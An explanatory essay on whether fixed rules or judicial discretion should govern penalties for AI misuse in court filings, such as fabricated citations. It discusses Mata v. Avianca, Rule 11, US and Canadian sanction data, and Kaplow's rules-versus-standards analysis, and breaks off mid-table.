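# Predictable rules or case-by-case judgment in punishing the misuse of AI

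## What counts as misuse of AI, and who punishes it?

In the cases courts and publishers have dealt with since 2023, misuse of AI usually means submitting text written by a language model without checking it. The text often contains a fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a case, paper or quotation that does not exist. Misuse also includes using AI without saying so where disclosure is required, and using it where it is forbidden. Judges fine lawyers, preprint servers (sites where researchers post papers before peer review) suspend authors, and universities discipline students. Few of them announce the penalty beforehand, and similar acts can have very different consequences. Lawyers have long argued over whether published rules or case-by-case judgment handle misconduct better. Most of the evidence on AI comes from US courts.

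*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a minor injury claim, drew wide attention to the problem, and Judge P. Kevin Castel described what happened in unusual detail. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz had practised for about thirty years, always in state courts, and his firm's research service covered few federal cases, so he used ChatGPT. He asked it to argue his side, then to supply cases, then to supply more, and it kept producing them. Schwartz could not appear in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, 2023, after reading it for style but looking up none of the cases.

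Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the decisions. Castel could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca sent excerpts, under oath, from decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One named real appeals judges and had a plausible citation, which actually belongs to a different case. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish." Another cited itself as precedent. LoDuca had also got extra time by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation. Neither LoDuca nor his colleague Steven Schwartz mentioned ChatGPT to the court until May 25.

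Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed one $5,000 penalty on them and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He did not treat using ChatGPT as an offence in itself, and saw "nothing inherently improper" in a lawyer's use of a reliable AI tool. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief or his own orders.

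### Why language models invent citations

Schwartz told the court he had assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine," but a language model without a search tool does not look anything up. It produces text that resembles the text it learned from, and a false citation can resemble that text as well as a true one does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns patterns from a large body of text. Spelling has patterns, but a stranger's birthday has none, so the model can only memorise it or guess. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The volume and page number of an obscure court decision seem to be the same sort of fact. Later training could teach a model to say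 "I don't know," but most of the tests that developers use give one point for a right answer and nothing for that response, so guessing is the better policy.

Models also often state guesses as if they were facts. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that the models it tested gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, and that 40.2% of their unhedged answers were wrong. A lawyer therefore cannot tell real cases from invented ones by how confidently a model cites them.

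It is less clear how long this will last. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid such errors on every possible input, but the proof does little to show how often a given model will invent a case. The number of court cases involving invented citations may now be falling. Damien Charlotin, a data consultant who tracks these cases, found fewer of them worldwide in 2026 and credits both better models and wider awareness, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026).

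### Three duties and their enforcers

The most common duty is to check what one files in court. Since the summer of 2026, everyone who signs a paper filed in Florida's state courts has vouched that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." According to the National Law Review, this binds self-represented litigants (people who appear without a lawyer) as well as attorneys. Connecticut's state judges went further in June 2026. According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, filers must independently verify AI-generated evidence as well as citations, or risk losing the whole case. From the start of 2027, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, will require lawyers and self-represented parties to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation.

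Disclosure rules penalize different people than rules against misleading the court do. Some judges require litigants to say whether they used AI, through standing orders, which are published requirements for every case before that judge. A lawyer who uses AI, checks every line and doesn't disclose the use breaks such an order without misleading anyone about the law. A lawyer can also comply with the disclosure requirement and still mislead the court by citing invented cases.

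Courts rarely ban AI outright. *Expand FRCP Rule 11 to exclude Artificial Intelligence* (Moseley, 2025), a letter to the committee that drafts the federal rules, proposes something close to a ban. Teachers often bar AI from exams and essays. Publishers have also tried bans. The journal *Science* forbade text from ChatGPT in its papers in January 2023, but that November it began to allow it if authors disclosed it.

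Judges do most of the visible enforcement, and they can also refer lawyers to the bar authorities, which can suspend or disbar them. Bar rules may set a higher threshold than court rules do. New York's rule forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement of law to a court, which on its face does not cover a lawyer who merely failed to check. In research, journals and conferences can reject a paper or bar its authors, and universities run their own misconduct procedures. The preprint server arXiv, which physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use heavily, acts before peer review. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced in May 2026 that authors are responsible for everything in their papers, however they produced it, and that clear proof of unchecked AI output brings a one-year ban (post reproduced in FlowingData, 2026).

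Many of these consequences are informal penalties, such as a warning, a reprimand or a quiet rejection, and follow no published scale. Courts supply so much of the evidence because, unlike most other bodies, they publish their reasons along with the names and the sums.

### How Rule 11 works

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the main basis for the penalty in *Mata*, governs papers filed in civil cases in US federal trial courts. By presenting a paper to the court, a lawyer or self-represented litigant certifies, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances," that it serves no improper purpose, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. The duty continues for as long as they rely on the paper. The rule does not mention citations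 to nonexistent cases, but Castel applied it to them by reasoning that a fake opinion is not "existing law."

The opposing party can ask for a sanction, but must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and a lawyer who does so in time avoids the sanction. The judge can also order the signer to explain why the filing did not break the rule, with no grace period. To make up for that, some courts require more proof when the judge acts alone. The appeals court that binds New York's federal judges requires subjective bad faith, and Castel stressed that poor and sloppy research would not have met that test, so he could not have imposed any penalty without finding bad faith. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026), a survey of Rule 11 cases on AI by a legal writing professor at Brooklyn Law School, cites *United States v. Cohen* (2024), from the same Manhattan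 court, where the judge found no bad faith and imposed no sanction for invented cases. Other appeals courts apply an objective test of reasonableness. A careless but honest lawyer may therefore be fined in one region and not in another, even if each judge applies the local law correctly.

A judge who finds a violation "may" impose a sanction but need not. Any sanction must be limited to "what suffices to deter repetition of the conduct" by the offender or by others in a similar position. The drafters' notes list options that include striking the paper, issuing a reprimand, requiring courses, ordering a fine paid to the court, and making a referral to disciplinary authorities. The opponent can recover legal fees under the rule only after asking for sanctions. A law firm normally shares its lawyers' liability. The rule's text specifies no amounts.

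Judge Castel's reasons for setting the penalty at $5,000 show how much discretion he had. He weighed the embarrassing publicity, the lawyers' remorse, their clean disciplinary records and the absence of any financial motive. He ordered no training because the firm had already arranged some, and no payment of fees because Avianca's lawyers had not asked for them. These reasons are sensible, but another lawyer could not have used them to predict the penalty for citing six invented cases.

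### The duty and the penalty are separate choices

Calls for "clear rules" on AI tend to confuse how precisely an institution describes the forbidden act with how much of the penalty it settles in advance. Legal theorists call a command a rule if people can know its content before they act ("no filing may cite a case that does not exist") and a standard if whoever judges the act supplies the content afterwards ("make a reasonable inquiry"). By that definition, Rule 11 is largely a standard, despite its name. A penalty is codified if an institution publishes it, as a figure or a range, before the conduct occurs. If the institution publishes none, the decision-maker has discretion, meaning the freedom to choose whether to punish and how much.

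| | Open penalty | Fixed or compulsory penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vague duty | Rule 11 today | Rule 11 from 1983 to 1993 |
| Precise duty | A judge's order requiring a certificate about AI; Florida's filing rule | A set price for each false citation |

Some courts prefer to keep the duty general and leave the penalty unspecified, while still warning lawyers clearly. The federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, has no plans for AI-specific orders, but the law firm Baker Botts (2026) reports that Judge Leonie Brinkema said in June that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions.

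From 1983 to 1993, Rule 11 kept its general duty but required judges to sanction violations. In a decision from that period, published by Justia, the Supreme Court wrote that someone who signs without a reasonable inquiry "shall be sanctioned." Judges still chose the kind and size of the sanction. A "fixed" scheme may therefore settle whether there will be a penalty without settling how large it will be.

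Most recent reforms define clearly what is forbidden but leave the penalty to the judge. In May 2026, Barksdale (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Florida, asked the rules committee in *Rules Suggestion* to add a line to Rule 11 requiring signers to certify also that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited." She took the idea from the Florida Supreme Court, whose text lets courts impose whatever sanctions they think appropriate, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out in *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI*. Barksdale's line would likewise leave Rule 11's penalties as they are, so lawyers in either system would have little idea what penalty to expect. Penalties are least predictable under the Tenth Circuit's new rule, where the judges' options, as Henderson lists them, range from disregarding one argument, through fines and payment of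 the opponent's fees, to dismissing the appeal.

Few institutions have settled both what counts as misuse and who punishes it. Oregon's Court of Appeals has, by setting a fine for each false citation. arXiv comes close, with the same penalty for everyone and a high threshold for imposing it. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told the CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation," such as references to papers that do not exist or leftover notes from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Someone must still find the evidence and decide what counts as incontrovertible. *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), in Times Higher Education, reports that experts doubt anyone can police the ban at arXiv's scale. If two authors cite the same invented reference, one can therefore be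 banned for a year while the other is not, because a moderator noticed only one of them.

### Variation and disparity

Enforcement variance is the spread of penalties across similar conduct, whatever the cause, including differences in detection, local law, the offender's circumstances and the judge's temperament. Unwarranted disparity is the more troubling part of that spread, which comes from who decides rather than from what the person did. Rodriguez found that individual fines on lawyers in these cases ranged from $250 to $7,500, but those two figures alone are not enough to determine how much of the variance is unwarranted.

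Some of the variation in penalties is justified. If two lawyers each file six invented cases, and one withdraws them the next morning while the other swears for two months that they are real, few people would want the same penalty for both. Rule 11's test also produces unequal sums by design, because the amount that deters a solo practitioner may be trivial to a large firm. Timing also matters. Schwartz said in 2023 that he had not imagined a chatbot could make up a case, and although Castel disbelieved much of his account, the excuse was at least plausible then. A lawyer who offers it in late 2026, after three years of publicity, has arguably been more careless.

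The argument for limiting judges' discretion starts with the several roles they may hold at once. In *Mata*, Judge Castel quoted an earlier warning that a court imposing sanctions may be acting "as accuser, fact finder and sentencing judge," and concluded that courts should show restraint. Judges differ in how much restraint they think this requires. If another judge had reached a different result for Schwartz and LoDuca on the same papers, false affidavit and apologies, the difference would have been unwarranted disparity.

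No one can run that experiment on a single case, so researchers have to compare different cases and judge which ones are alike. How much disparity they find depends heavily on that judgment. A researcher who matched cases by the number of invented citations would pair Schwartz with a lawyer who confessed at once, and would record the gap between their penalties as disparity, when most of it reflects Schwartz's two months of evasion.

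## How much do penalties for similar misuse differ?

The best count of what happens to people who cite invented cases comes from Canada. In *Inconsistent consequences*, Macintosh Zheng (2026), a former Toronto litigator, collected all 177 public decisions from February 2024 to June 2026 in which a Canadian court or tribunal flagged an invented citation or another misuse of AI. The decisions came from 49 courts and tribunals. In 151 of them, someone had cited a case that does not exist. The other 26 included made-up statements of law and invented quotations from real cases.

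In 60 decisions the judge or adjudicator noticed the problem and imposed no consequence. Another 82 ended in a warning. The remaining 35 brought a serious sanction, such as an order to pay the other side's costs, a referral to a regulator or the striking of a filing. The costs orders also varied widely. One lawyer had to pay $17,550 (in Canadian dollars), while another order was for $100. Lawyers had to pay five of the 16 costs orders themselves. Those five totalled $18,450, and the four smaller ones averaged $225.

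### Courts and tribunals in Canada

Some of this variation in penalties comes from the kind of body that hears the case. Courts imposed a serious sanction in 37.8% of their 74 decisions, while administrative tribunals, which decide matters such as employment and benefit claims, did so in 6.8% of 103. Both gave warnings in about 46% of cases, but tribunals took no action in 46.6% of theirs, compared with 16.2% for courts.

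Tribunals may look more lenient than courts simply because they see more self-represented litigants, even if adjudicators treat people exactly as judges do. Self-represented litigants account for 84.7% of the Canadian decisions and received a serious sanction in 15.3% of their cases, compared with 44.4% for parties with lawyers. Macintosh Zheng does not break the figures down by forum and representation together, but the totals are enough to test this explanation.

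Converting the percentages to counts gives 28 serious sanctions in 74 court decisions and 7 in 103 tribunal decisions. Self-represented litigants received 23 in 150 decisions, and represented parties received 12 in 27. The objection is strongest if courts imposed all 12 of the sanctions on represented parties. In that case, self-represented litigants received the courts' other 16 sanctions and all 7 of the tribunals'.

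The remaining unknown is how many represented parties were in court altogether. There must have been at least 12. Each extra one would take the place of a self-represented litigant among the courts' 74 decisions, so the same 16 sanctions would fall on fewer people and the courts would look harsher. The number most favourable to the objection is therefore exactly 12, which gives this split:

| | Decisions | Serious sanctions | Rate |
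|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented, in court | 62 | 16 | 25.8% |
| Self-represented, in a tribunal | 88 | 7 | 8.0% |
| Represented, in court | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Represented, in a tribunal | 15 | 0 | 0% |

Even if courts had seriously sanctioned every represented party and tribunals none, which is far-fetched, a self-represented litigant would still have been about three times as likely to receive a serious sanction in court as in a tribunal. Every other way of dividing the serious sanctions between represented and self-represented parties that fits the totals gives a wider gap. Representation can therefore explain only part of the original difference, which was more than fivefold.

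The exact ratio is less certain, since tribunals imposed only seven serious sanctions in all. Tribunals also have sensible reasons to be lenient that don't depend on what the litigant did. Macintosh Zheng points out that they carry heavy caseloads, and that an adjudicator can often disregard the false citation and decide the case on the remaining arguments. Finding that AI produced a citation takes time and evidence, and some tribunals may lack the power to order costs.

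### Fines and fee awards in the United States

Rodriguez found fines of $250 to $7,500 in a list of 50 federal rulings on lawyers who filed false material, from *Mata* in June 2023 to November 2025. Judges sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11 in 43 of the rulings and under other powers in two, and imposed no sanctions in five. The list leaves out rulings that only warned a lawyer, such as *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe* (2025), in which a judge in California found three nonexistent citations and reminded the lawyer of the rules. It therefore probably overstates how often judges punish the lawyers they catch.

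Thirty-one of the rulings included a fine, counting one that a magistrate judge had only recommended. The median fine was $2,000 and the most common was $1,000. The amounts did not closely follow the number of false citations. A lawyer in Georgia who cited nine nonexistent cases was fined $1,000, and so was one in Louisiana who cited a single nonexistent case and invented one quotation. The table below lists the rulings in which lawyers cited two or three nonexistent cases and little or nothing else was false.

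| Nonexistent cases | Ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two | *Iovino* (Virginia, October 2024) | No sanction |
| Two | *Gauthier* (Texas, November 2024) | $2,000, training, notice to the client |
| Two | *Bevins* (Pennsylvania, April 2025) | No fine; removal from the case, notice to the client and the state bar |
| Two | *Davis* (Indiana, September 2025) | $7,500 recommended, notice to the client, disciplinary referral |
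| Three | *Cohen* (New York, March 2024) | No sanction |
| Three | *Hall* (New York, August 2025) | No sanction |
| Three | *Nora* (Louisiana, August 2025) | $1,000, training, disciplinary referral |
| Three | *Oneto* (California, October 2025) | $1,000, training, notice to the client and the state bar |
| Three | *Cojom* (Connecticut, November 2025) | $500 |

The lawyer in *Cohen* had received the three cases from his client, Michael Cohen, and believed that another lawyer, whose skill he trusted, had found them. The judge therefore saw extreme carelessness at most, which is not enough for a penalty under New York's bad-faith test. The judge in *Hall* compared its lawyer's conduct to *Cohen* and reached the same result. Rodriguez places three other appeals courts, including the one that covers California, somewhere between the bad-faith test and the objective one, since they look for conduct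 "akin to a contempt of court."

The legal test does not explain every difference in penalties, however. Connecticut is in the same appeals region as New York, and the lawyer in *Cojom* still had to pay $500. The lawyers may have differed in what they knew or how they responded, which can't be determined by counting citations.

Orders to pay the opponent's legal fees vary far more than fines. In Rodriguez's list they range from $1,485 to $85,567.75, the largest against a Florida lawyer who put false material into seven filings. These awards depend mostly on how many hours the other side spent on the problem and what its lawyers charge, so two people who file the same brief can owe very different amounts if one faced a more expensive firm.

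Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted the US entries in Damien Charlotin's public database of court cases involving material invented by AI. The largest sum against a lawyer was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, which a federal court in Oregon decided in two orders in December 2025 and March 2026. The judge held that deleting the invented cases while keeping the legal claims they supported did not correct the error, and called it a coverup. The median was $3,000 across the 158 US entries in which a lawyer was ordered to pay more than a dollar, although that figure mixes fines with fees.

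Penalties can differ just as much within a single month. According to Charlotin's entries for November 2025, a federal judge in Colorado imposed a $3,000 fine and then $25,000 in costs on a lawyer who had cited four invented cases and misrepresented four real ones. A week earlier, a federal judge in California only admonished a lawyer who had cited two invented cases and misquoted a statute. The Colorado lawyer's filing was worse, but not by enough, it seems, to justify a $28,000 difference.

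### *Johnson v. Dunn* and *Fletcher v. Experian*

Judges also disagree about what kind of penalty works, as two federal rulings from 2025 and 2026 show. In the first, lawyers from the firm Butler Snow were defending the former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. A partner, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for cases on two routine procedural points and added the results to two motions. William Cranford, who signed and filed the motions, checked Reeves's additions for typing errors but did not look up any of the cases. Johnson's lawyers identified five false citations.

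In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, Reeves, Cranford and the head of their group, William Lunsford, over false citations that came from ChatGPT. It also removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but did not fine them. The lawyers had admitted the source of the citations within three days of the judge's order to explain them in May 2025. Cranford and Lunsford apologized, and Reeves asked the judge not to punish his colleagues for his error. The judge considered suspending the three from practising in that court as well, but the results of the firm's own investigation weighed against it. She released the firm and two other lawyers without sanction.

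Heather Hersh's case went very differently. Her firm was appealing an earlier sanction for failing to investigate a client's claims, and she filed a reply brief with 16 invented quotations and five serious misstatements of law or fact. When the judges asked for an explanation, she said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. She mentioned AI only after they asked about it directly. The judges searched the case summaries on several of the sites she named and found none of the quotations. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) called Hersh's account evasive and misleading and ordered her to pay $2,500.

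Hersh's brief contained about four times as many false items as the Alabama motions, and she misled the court about them. Yet most lawyers would rather pay her $2,500 penalty than lose a case and face a bar investigation. Some differences might justify a somewhat heavier penalty in Alabama. Most of Hersh's false quotations were attached to real cases, which a reader could at least look up, while the Alabama lawyers had mostly cited cases that do not exist. Two of the Alabama lawyers were also partners who supervised others. But these differences seem too small to outweigh Hersh's evasions.

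Three judges who thought lawyers were undeterred chose different penalties. The Alabama judge gave this as another reason for going beyond a fine, writing that the reprimands and modest fines common in other courts were failing to deter lawyers. She added that they do little when a client learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer on, as Alabama had. Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse, but chose a $2,500 penalty. Another federal judge in Alabama, Terry Moorer, said that basic reprimands and small fines were not enough, according to Fox News' *Federal judge fines, reprimands lawyer who used AI to draft court filings*. He imposed a reprimand and a $5,000 fine, and asked a court panel to consider taking the lawyer off the list for court-appointed criminal cases.

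This part of the difference looks like unwarranted disparity, because it comes from judges' different views about what deters misuse. The Alabama judge's decision has a reasonable defence. She relied on the court's inherent power rather than Rule 11, but that rule allows judges to consider what will deter other lawyers, and a judge who sees fines failing has grounds to try something else. But a lawyer cannot know in advance which judges have lost faith in fines. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?*, a critique from a legal technology group, describes the ruling as an escalation that could alter careers and questions whether severe public sanctions are the right response to such errors.

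Penalties like these are also hard to put on a single scale. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* reports that a judge ordered a former lawyer at the large firm Gordon Rees to give the opinion criticizing her to every client, opposing lawyer and judge in her active cases. Such an order could easily cost a lawyer with many clients more than any fine in Rodriguez's list, but it would count as zero in a comparison of dollar amounts.

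### Which differences are justified?

The amount of false material is a good reason for a heavier penalty, though judges apply it unevenly. Three lawyers in Oklahoma who filed 28 false or misleading citations across eleven papers had to pay a total of $6,000 in fines and $23,495.90 in fees. Their opponents and the judge had far more to sort out than they would with one bad citation. A lawyer's role matters too. After a filing in Wyoming cited eight nonexistent cases, the judge fined the lawyer who drafted it $3,000 and two others whose names were on it $1,000 each.

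Repetition also justifies a heavier penalty, but only if the lawyer had a chance to learn. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and identifies five lawyers who appeared more than once. Courts called out one of them, the family lawyer William Panichi, in four cases within 30 days. If he filed some of those papers after a judge had already objected, a warning had plainly failed to stop him. If he filed them all beforehand, the rulings are closer to four findings of the same bad habit, and four full penalties would be harsh.

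There is more evidence linking penalties to candour after discovery. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent, resolved US cases involving lawyers from Charlotin's database. Nearly every case with highly significant errors ended in a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also substantially more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed someone else, repeated the misconduct or introduced new errors, and markedly less common when they promptly admitted the mistake.

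In *Fletcher*, the judges wrote that Hersh would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility. Vaquill quotes a similar remark from the federal appeals court for the western states, which in June 2026 fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. A Colorado lawyer who found the false cases before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern was suspended in 2023 for a year and a day, but had to serve only 90 days. In February 2026, nine days before *Fletcher*, the Tenth Circuit fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 and sent its order to her state's disciplinary authorities. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that she had admitted using AI to write a brief in her own suit against Frontier Airlines.

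Candour may achieve less than it seems to, for two reasons. Outsiders learn much of what they know about a lawyer's response from the opinion of the judge who set the penalty, and a judge who has imposed a heavy penalty has good reason to dwell on the lawyer's evasions. Lawyers may also confess more readily when the mistake is small. The Alabama lawyers were removed from the case even though they confessed within days.

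Legal training is the clearest reason to treat people differently. A lawyer has a professional duty to read the cases and usually has a paid research service to find them. Many self-represented litigants have neither the training nor the money. In *Grimmer v. Citibank*, a Minnesota case in Charlotin's database, a self-represented plaintiff admitted relying on an AI drafting tool and apologized. The judge dismissed the complaint but declined to add a Rule 11 sanction for citing nonexistent cases. But a federal court in Mississippi made another self-represented litigant pay the costs Amazon incurred responding to invented citations.

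Other causes of variation are much harder to defend to the person who pays, such as the choice between a court and a tribunal, the judge's own view of whether fines work, and the hourly rate of the opposing lawyers. The bad-faith test is a less clear case, because New York's federal judges must apply it. Rodriguez, who wants to amend Rule 11 partly to remove that test, concludes that judges have treated these violations inconsistently.

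### What the Charlotin database includes and misses

Many of these comparisons depend on Charlotin's database, so its limits affect them too. He began it in April 2025, after noticing how little data there was on AI errors in court papers. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on false material from an AI tool, and discussed the use of AI more than in passing. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call.

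Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds them through tips, targeted searches and automated extraction. He covers the United States best because American court records are easier to obtain. A country with few entries may just have courts that publish less, so comparisons between countries are risky.

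The total includes warnings, admonishments and orders to explain as well as sanctions, and many entries record no consequence at all. When Vaquill counted in October, self-represented litigants made up 885 of the 1,492 US entries and lawyers 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries were marked as having a professional sanction. Some of the rest may still lead to one, because an order to explain often comes months before the penalty.

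The recent decline in cases may also be smaller than it appears. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. But the database grew by about 150 entries between October 10 and the publication of Robert's article, which is more than the fourth-quarter count. At least thirty or so of the new entries therefore seem to be older decisions that Charlotin found late, and the third-quarter figure will probably rise.

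The larger gap is misuse that nobody notices. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests in which legal research tools built to look up real sources still produced false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are now a few generations old, but lawyers have asked them a great many questions, and 587 US entries would be a tiny share of the errors. Either lawyers catch nearly all the errors before filing, or opponents and judges miss many of them. No one has measured which. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in her cases were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Large firms may check more carefully, or they may be better at withdrawing a bad brief before a judge sees it.

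Some cases never reach the public record. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who withdraws a false citation within the 21-day grace period leaves the judge nothing to rule on. A judge may also give a warning at a hearing without recording it, and an adjudicator may disregard a false citation without mentioning it. If tribunals do this more often than courts, as Macintosh Zheng's account of their workload suggests, the Canadian gap is wider than the published figures show. Most of the missing cases are ones in which the offender paid nothing, so the public record makes the typical penalty look heavier than it is.

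## When is a precise rule better than a broad standard?

Some of the variation in penalties comes from how courts word their rules. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, and each judge decides afterwards what that inquiry should have included. A court could specify this in advance, but writing a precise rule takes work, and the rule may fit some cases badly.

### The cost of deciding early or late

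In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice largely as a question of who works out what the law requires, and when. Lawmakers who write a rule must do this beforehand, so rules usually take more work to create. A standard leaves the work to people deciding how to act and to the judges who later assess them, and they may have to repeat it each time a case comes up. Rules are therefore better suited to conduct that is frequent and similar, and standards to conduct that is rare or varied.

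A simple formula captures the trade-off. Let $F$ be the one-off cost of writing the command and $v$ the cost per case of legal advice and adjudication, with the subscript R for the rule and S for the standard. After $N$ cases the rule has cost $F_R + N v_R$ and the standard $F_S + N v_S$. The two totals are equal at the break-even number

$$N^* = \frac{F_R - F_S}{v_S - v_R}$$

and beyond it the rule is cheaper, provided that each case costs less under the rule.

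Suppose drafting and consulting on a precise rule about citations would cost a court system $300,000, a general standard would cost only $20,000, and the rule would save $350 per case. The court system would recover the extra $280,000 after 800 cases. These figures are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the rule saved only $50 per case, recovering the extra cost would take 5,600 cases. If the court system copied another court's text and spent only $30,000 on the rule, it would take 29 cases at the original saving of $350.

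What counts as a case depends on who looks up the law. The legal scholar Eric Posner restates Kaplow's model in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*. If nobody looks up the law before acting, only enforcement costs matter, and $N$ is the number of disputes. If people take legal advice under both rules and standards, $N$ also includes everyone who takes advice and never ends up in court. If some people look up a rule but wouldn't look up a standard, because reading a code is easier than studying past decisions, the rule also prevents some harm. Lawyers file far more papers than judges sanction, so it makes a large difference which of these are counted. If a precise rule saved one dollar of legal uncertainty per paper, 280,000 papers would cover its extra cost before any judge punished anyone.

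Posner doubts that lawmakers can make this calculation. They would need to know the cost of drafting, the price of legal advice, and the chance of harm with and without knowledge of the law. They could guess, but then they would need a way to decide whether guessing was good enough, then a way to make that decision, and so on indefinitely. Lawmakers who knew enough to choose correctly between a rule and a standard might also know enough to write the rule. In practice, he argues, legislatures and courts mostly imitate earlier law. These objections are a good reason to distrust any exact break-even number, but a weaker reason to distrust rough comparisons. Posner accepts that such models can draw attention to the right variables.

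### Where fabricated citations fall

Fabricated citations seem well suited to a rule because they are frequent and alike. Vaquill's count of 1,492 US entries is well above the illustrative 800, and the same question, whether the cited case exists, applies to every citation.

But those cases are spread across many institutions, and each one that writes its own rule has to pay to draft it. The English barrister Matthew Lee had found only 100 suspected or confirmed cases in the whole United Kingdom by October 2026, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. The 177 Canadian decisions came from 49 courts and tribunals, fewer than four each on average. At a saving of $350 per case, a tribunal with four cases could justify spending only $1,400 more on a rule than on a standard. A small tribunal could avoid most of the drafting cost, though, by copying Florida's line,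 as Barksdale did.

The saving per case may also be smaller than it looks, because precedent can turn a standard into something close to a rule. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin 2000) gives the example of a law that apartments must be "habitable." If a court holds that an apartment without heat is not habitable, and later courts follow that decision, landlords know they must provide heat, though they may not know whether they must fix a leaky roof. Something similar has happened since *Mata*. Judges still disagree about bad faith and penalties, but hardly anyone defends an invented case as existing law. A rule that only forbids invented cases would therefore save judges little time. It would save more if it also settled whether an honest mistake counts as a violation, or how much the signer must pay.

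People without legal training would gain more from a precise rule than from a broad standard. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most decisions on AI misuse worldwide involve people representing themselves. They can read one line on a court form, but few will study how judges have interpreted "reasonable inquiry."

A precise rule against fictitious citations works best if it applies regardless of how the citation was produced. On December 4, 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a criminal appeal brief that cited two fictitious cases. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted checking too little but denied using generative AI to write that part, and the court did not determine where the cases came from. It removed the citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred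 the matter to its disciplinary counsel, since lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI. Under a rule against "AI-generated citations," someone would first have had to establish where the citations came from, which is unnecessary under a rule against citing nonexistent cases.

### Errors that a precise rule misses, and harmless acts that it catches

A rule is under-inclusive if it permits conduct that falls within its purpose, and over-inclusive if it forbids harmless conduct. A rule against citing nonexistent cases is under-inclusive because it doesn't cover misrepresented precedents or false quotations. An analysis in Social Science Space of incidents up to December 2025 found that both were frequent, though less common than fabricated citations. In *Matter of Matos* (2025), a New York court publicly censured a lawyer whose entry in Charlotin's database lists three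 misrepresentations of case law and no invented cases.

Sometimes an attempt to correct a fabrication introduces a subtler error. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose law clerk had caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. He asked the chatbot Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotations that either did not appear in the earlier rulings or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. Hicks adds that AI can also produce an argument that quietly hurts the client, an error no citation rule would cover.

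Florida's requirement that authorities be "accurately cited" also covers summaries of decisions, so someone has to decide how far a summary may stray before it becomes inaccurate. Lawyers have long described helpful precedents generously. A precise rule would take more work to write and might not be easier to apply. If judges took longer to apply a detailed rule than to use their ordinary judgment, the saving per case in the break-even formula would be negative, and no number of cases would justify the rule.

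A ban on AI can be too broad. Read literally, a ban on any text that an AI tool has altered would cover a writer who accepted a suggested comma. Exempting spell-checkers and grammar tools would fix this, but it would also permit some of the harm, since Social Science Space found that the proofreading tool Grammarly was among those involved in the incidents.

### Early or late, simple or complex

Rules as such are not necessarily to blame for these misfits. Kaplow separates the choice of whether to settle a command's content before or after people act from the choice of how detailed to make it, though people often treat the two as one. All four combinations are possible for AI in court papers.

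| | Content settled before the filing | Content settled after the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "No filing may cite a case that does not exist" | A judge applying "reasonable inquiry" asks only whether the cases exist |
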